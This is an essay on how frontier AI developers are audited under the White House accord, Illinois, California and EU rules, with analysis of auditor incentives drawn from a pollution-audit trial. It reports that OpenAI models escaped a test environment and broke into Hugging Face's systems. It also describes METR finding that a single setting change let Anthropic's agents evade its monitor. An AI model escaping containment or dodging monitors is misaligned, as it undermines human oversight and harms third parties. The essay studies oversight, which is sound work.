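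New York requires an outsider to examine a vendor's tool, but only to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. If the vendor sells the same tool in the EU, the assessment has to cover far more, but no outsider has to check it before the tool goes on sale.

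## Who audits the leading AI developers, and who checks the auditors?

In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI models can still decide whether to let outsiders audit them. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring such audits, starting in 2028. For now, outside scrutiny depends mostly on what the companies have promised and the terms they agree with each auditor.

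### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

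- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

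According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor has to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to read 1% of its AI agents' actions and flag a third of the harmful ones it reads. If the monitor does this, an auditor can report that it operates as intended, although it catches only about one harmful action in 300.

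The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no penalties, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment to a board review is weaker, as the White House said only that each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by January 31, according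 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies therefore have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early could point out weak standards while they are still easy to change, but one who helps write them would later be judging their own work.

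Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the gap is real.

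### Illinois, California and Virginia

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, imposes an audit duty on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that built an equally capable model with fewer operations than that would not have this duty.

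Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. From January 1, 2028, each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these and related duties.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audits check companies against their own standards. A company that skips a weapons-risk test would fail if it had promised to test every model, but could pass if it had promised to test "where appropriate". Such wording is already common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy, which provides for evaluations "by external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle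 to show that either company had broken its promise.

The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, but the developer can insist on supervised reading at its offices and restrict note-taking. The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

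Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by a law firm that advises AI companies, lists penalties under the Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can pursue them. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The firm also thinks the audit duty leaves the Illinois law more open to a federal challenge than similar laws in California and New York.

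Cooley (2026), another law firm, confirms that neither of those states requires an independent audit. California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. This approach produces information for later laws, but the officials responsible for verification may lack the staff and access to do it.

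California has since begun to regulate auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures from 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, covered audits against state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Those assessments could hold companies to more than their own promises.

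Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so a bill could follow in 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, helped with the Illinois and California bills, so it is not neutral about them. As things stand, Illinois will require audits but will not license the auditors. California will register auditors, but developers there will not have to hire one.

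### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

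*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code asks companies to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. One company might offer a week with a chat window and another a month with the full model. The Commission's AI Office, not the evaluators, decides whether the company complies, and it uses the company's report to do so, so this is an outside evaluation and not a full audit.

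| Regime | What an outsider examines | Criteria | Who sees the results | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's safety controls | Whether they work as the company intends | The board committee | The committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance with the Act's main duties | The Act and the company's own framework | The company sees everything; officials and the public see a redacted report | Penalties of up to $3 million |
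| California's SB 53 | Nothing, unless the company chooses | The company's own framework and the law's disclosure rules | The public sees the company's account | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code | The model | The code's rules for testing systemic risks | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | For breaking the Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

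### When the auditee chooses and pays

Under all four regimes, the developer normally chooses the outsider and pays any fee. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still decline to renew the contract of an auditor who criticises it.

Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and expects four more years of work if its report is favourable. A critical report would put $8 million at risk. If the firm overlooks a serious fault and the public finds out, it will lose $50 million in other business. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 16%. A dishonest auditor might do this calculation deliberately, but an honest one may also give the client the benefit of the doubt more often than the evidence justifies.

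Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the books. Bad audits may also be less likely to be exposed in AI, because few outsiders can repeat an audit that relied on confidential evidence.

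AI developers have some reason to want a strict auditor. Last July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An auditor who had found the weakness beforehand would have been worth a large fee. Developers have less incentive to pay for finding faults that mainly hurt other people.

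*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public documents about their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them. The paper covers only what companies and funders disclose, so there may be other funding links.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. The claim about the burden of proof holds only where a company may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger.

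In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht sees evaluators' ties to campaigners for mandatory evaluations as a political weakness, because evaluators stand to gain from such mandates. Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary commercial firms, less driven by a mission, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire them. This would deal with the conflict of interest over payment if those groups could afford the work and make developers cooperate.

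### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many plants there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

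The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

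Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports were not simply due to a lack of skill. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest threat of action from the regulator.

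The trial shows that the usual arrangement can badly corrupt audits, and that changing it can improve both the audits and the companies' conduct. But the trial can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus, so a government that adopted only one of these might not get the same result.

### How far the result carries over

The Gujarat reforms depended on measurements that someone else could check. An engineer could return to the same chimney, measure again and compare the reading with a legal limit. Audits of hiring tools, such as those New York City requires, are fairly similar, because a second auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same records, and there are enough employers to assign auditors at random.

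It is hard to check an audit of a leading AI developer by having a second auditor repeat it. If the two disagree about whether the company's monitoring is adequate, there may be no agreed standard that shows who is right. Paying the first auditor a bonus for accuracy would then reward agreement with the second, who could be wrong. The second auditor would also need the same confidential access, which adds to the developer's security concerns.

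Random checks are also weaker when there are few audits. If an inspector repeats one audit in five, a firm that falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of those audits repeated. A firm that audits one AI developer a year has only a 20% chance of having that year's audit repeated. But because the accord has six signatories, an inspector could re-examine part of every audit.

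The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants that the auditors reported. Under the accord, auditors report to the company, and nobody can penalise it for ignoring them. Better incentives might therefore make these audits more honest without changing what developers do. The finding about conflicts of interest probably carries over well, since AI auditors need future work as much as pollution auditors do, but the size of the improvement does not carry over.

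### Assignment, payment and accreditation

Central assignment and payment of auditors is the proposed remedy that deals most directly with the conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and a public body could choose the auditors and pay them from that fund. A developer could then no longer look for a lenient auditor or threaten to drop a strict one.

One drawback is that a newly assigned auditor has to learn how the company's systems work, which could take months. A fixed term of, say, three years would preserve some of that knowledge, and ruling out renewal would leave the auditor with no contract to protect. The pool of qualified auditors is also small, and many have already worked with the main developers. The body that chooses auditors would need its own safeguards, because a government that wants a particular model released quickly could pressure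 it too.

A milder remedy comes from US accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress made an independent committee of a public company's board responsible for hiring and paying its auditor. The accord gives board committees oversight of the auditors but does not clearly make them responsible for hiring and paying them. Adding this would be easy, but it would help less than in accounting, because false accounts hurt shareholders, whom directors represent, while an unsafe model may mostly hurt people with no say in choosing the board.

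*Accreditation* bodies check that audit firms are competent, with qualified staff and sound procedures, including procedures for staying impartial. The main international standard for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which covers firms that certify companies' AI management systems. This certification shows that a company has a proper process for setting goals, assigning responsibility and reviewing its work, but not that a model's failure rate is acceptable. An accredited firm might therefore be well qualified to audit a developer's procedures but unable to test its models.

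Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews, without making audits too expensive for smaller developers. Because accreditation also limits who can compete, governments should not let firms that already sell audits set the requirements.

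### Inspecting the auditors

An accredited firm can still do a poor audit, so someone has to review the finished work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for audits of US public companies. It inspects audit firms annually if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors read the working papers behind selected audits and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

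No one checks the auditors of AI developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes an oversight body that would designate the auditors and receive every full report, including the confidential parts. Comparing auditors' pass rates could also help. If one firm passed every client and the others failed a quarter of theirs, that firm's audits would merit a closer look, although its clients might really be better.

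Auditors need expertise that AI companies also want, and an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to criticise it. People move freely between organisations in this field. Since working on the report *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They were not auditors, and none of these moves is improper.

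*Cooling-off periods* address this by making people wait before they move between auditor and company. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and Williams's paper on embedded assessments suggests a cooling-off period mainly to protect the developer, by stopping evaluators from carrying its secrets to competitors. To protect the audit, evaluators also have to wait before joining the company they examined. A year's delay would make the work less attractive in a field with few qualified people, so the employer may have to pay evaluators while they wait.

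Auditors also need to be able to publish what they find. A contract can deny the developer a veto over publication, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, but the developer can still end the contract. US public companies must announce when they change auditors and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would make it harder to drop a critical auditor without public notice.

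### For and against embedding evaluators

The argument for embedding evaluators in a company, as Anthropic now does with METR, is that some faults are hard to see from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

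Charnock and colleagues list other advantages. Evaluators can ask for more data when an answer looks odd, and test whether a fix works in the real system. They can also use secure company computers, which may be safer than sending sensitive access over the internet. They already know the systems and have legal agreements in place if something goes wrong.

Auditors who work on site may still lack good access. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

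Developers also have reasonable objections to embedding auditors in their companies. Embedded auditors overhear conversations and pick up trade secrets outside the scope of their work. A court can order a company to hand over a report it would rather keep private, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company that accepts it takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid by refusing.

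Charnock and colleagues still recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain to them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents organisations that evaluate AI, has also endorsed embedding evaluators. Its support is evidence that evaluators think embedding is feasible, but its members would gain access and business from it.

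The advantages of having evaluators work inside a company seem to outweigh the objections for risks inside the company, which outsiders can hardly test any other way. The advantages are less clear for a model's public behaviour, which outsiders can test themselves. Evaluators who depend on the company for desks and daily information also need an outside body to review their work.

### Who decides what to redact

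Some redactions are clearly justified. If METR had published the exact setting before Anthropic fixed the flaw, anyone inside the network could have used it to hide an agent's activity. Developers also argue that they will share more with auditors if they know trade secrets will stay private.

A company with something to hide often decides what is secret. Under the Illinois Act, the developer itself redacts whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Even the attorney general receives the redacted version. But the Act also exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that they might obtain one.

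Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also mention a clause letting a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would encourage the selective publication seen under New York City's law.

The proposal for independent verification organisations offers a better compromise. The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report. A business that uses the model would receive the findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets, and others could learn from anonymous summaries of common failures. The public would still have to trust the oversight body, but that body would not be selling a product. Illinois could achieve most of this by sending the full report to its officials, since the exemption from public records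 requests already exists.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Even an independent auditor with full access is of little use if the company ignores the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. It covered 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 findings and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

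Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company announced it publicly and attributed it to the finding. Companies may have repaired some faults quietly, perhaps because an announcement would invite lawsuits or help attackers. If they quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that had no counted response, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study therefore shows that outsiders, including regulators that rely on published information, usually can't tell whether a company has acted, but it can't show that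 companies ignore most warnings.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for response and follow-up would help. One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the paper recommending embedded assessments, so the two papers are not entirely independent support for closer oversight.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes what such rules might require. The company would document what it had done about each finding, and why, and send this record to the auditor and the oversight body. The auditor would then test the fix in the setting where people use the system and check that it had not broken anything else.

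Neither the accord nor the Illinois Act goes this far. The accord leaves follow-up to the company's board. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to recommend improvements if the developer has materially deviated from the rules, but it doesn't require the developer to adopt them or explain why it won't. The EU already requires large online platforms to do one or the other within a month.
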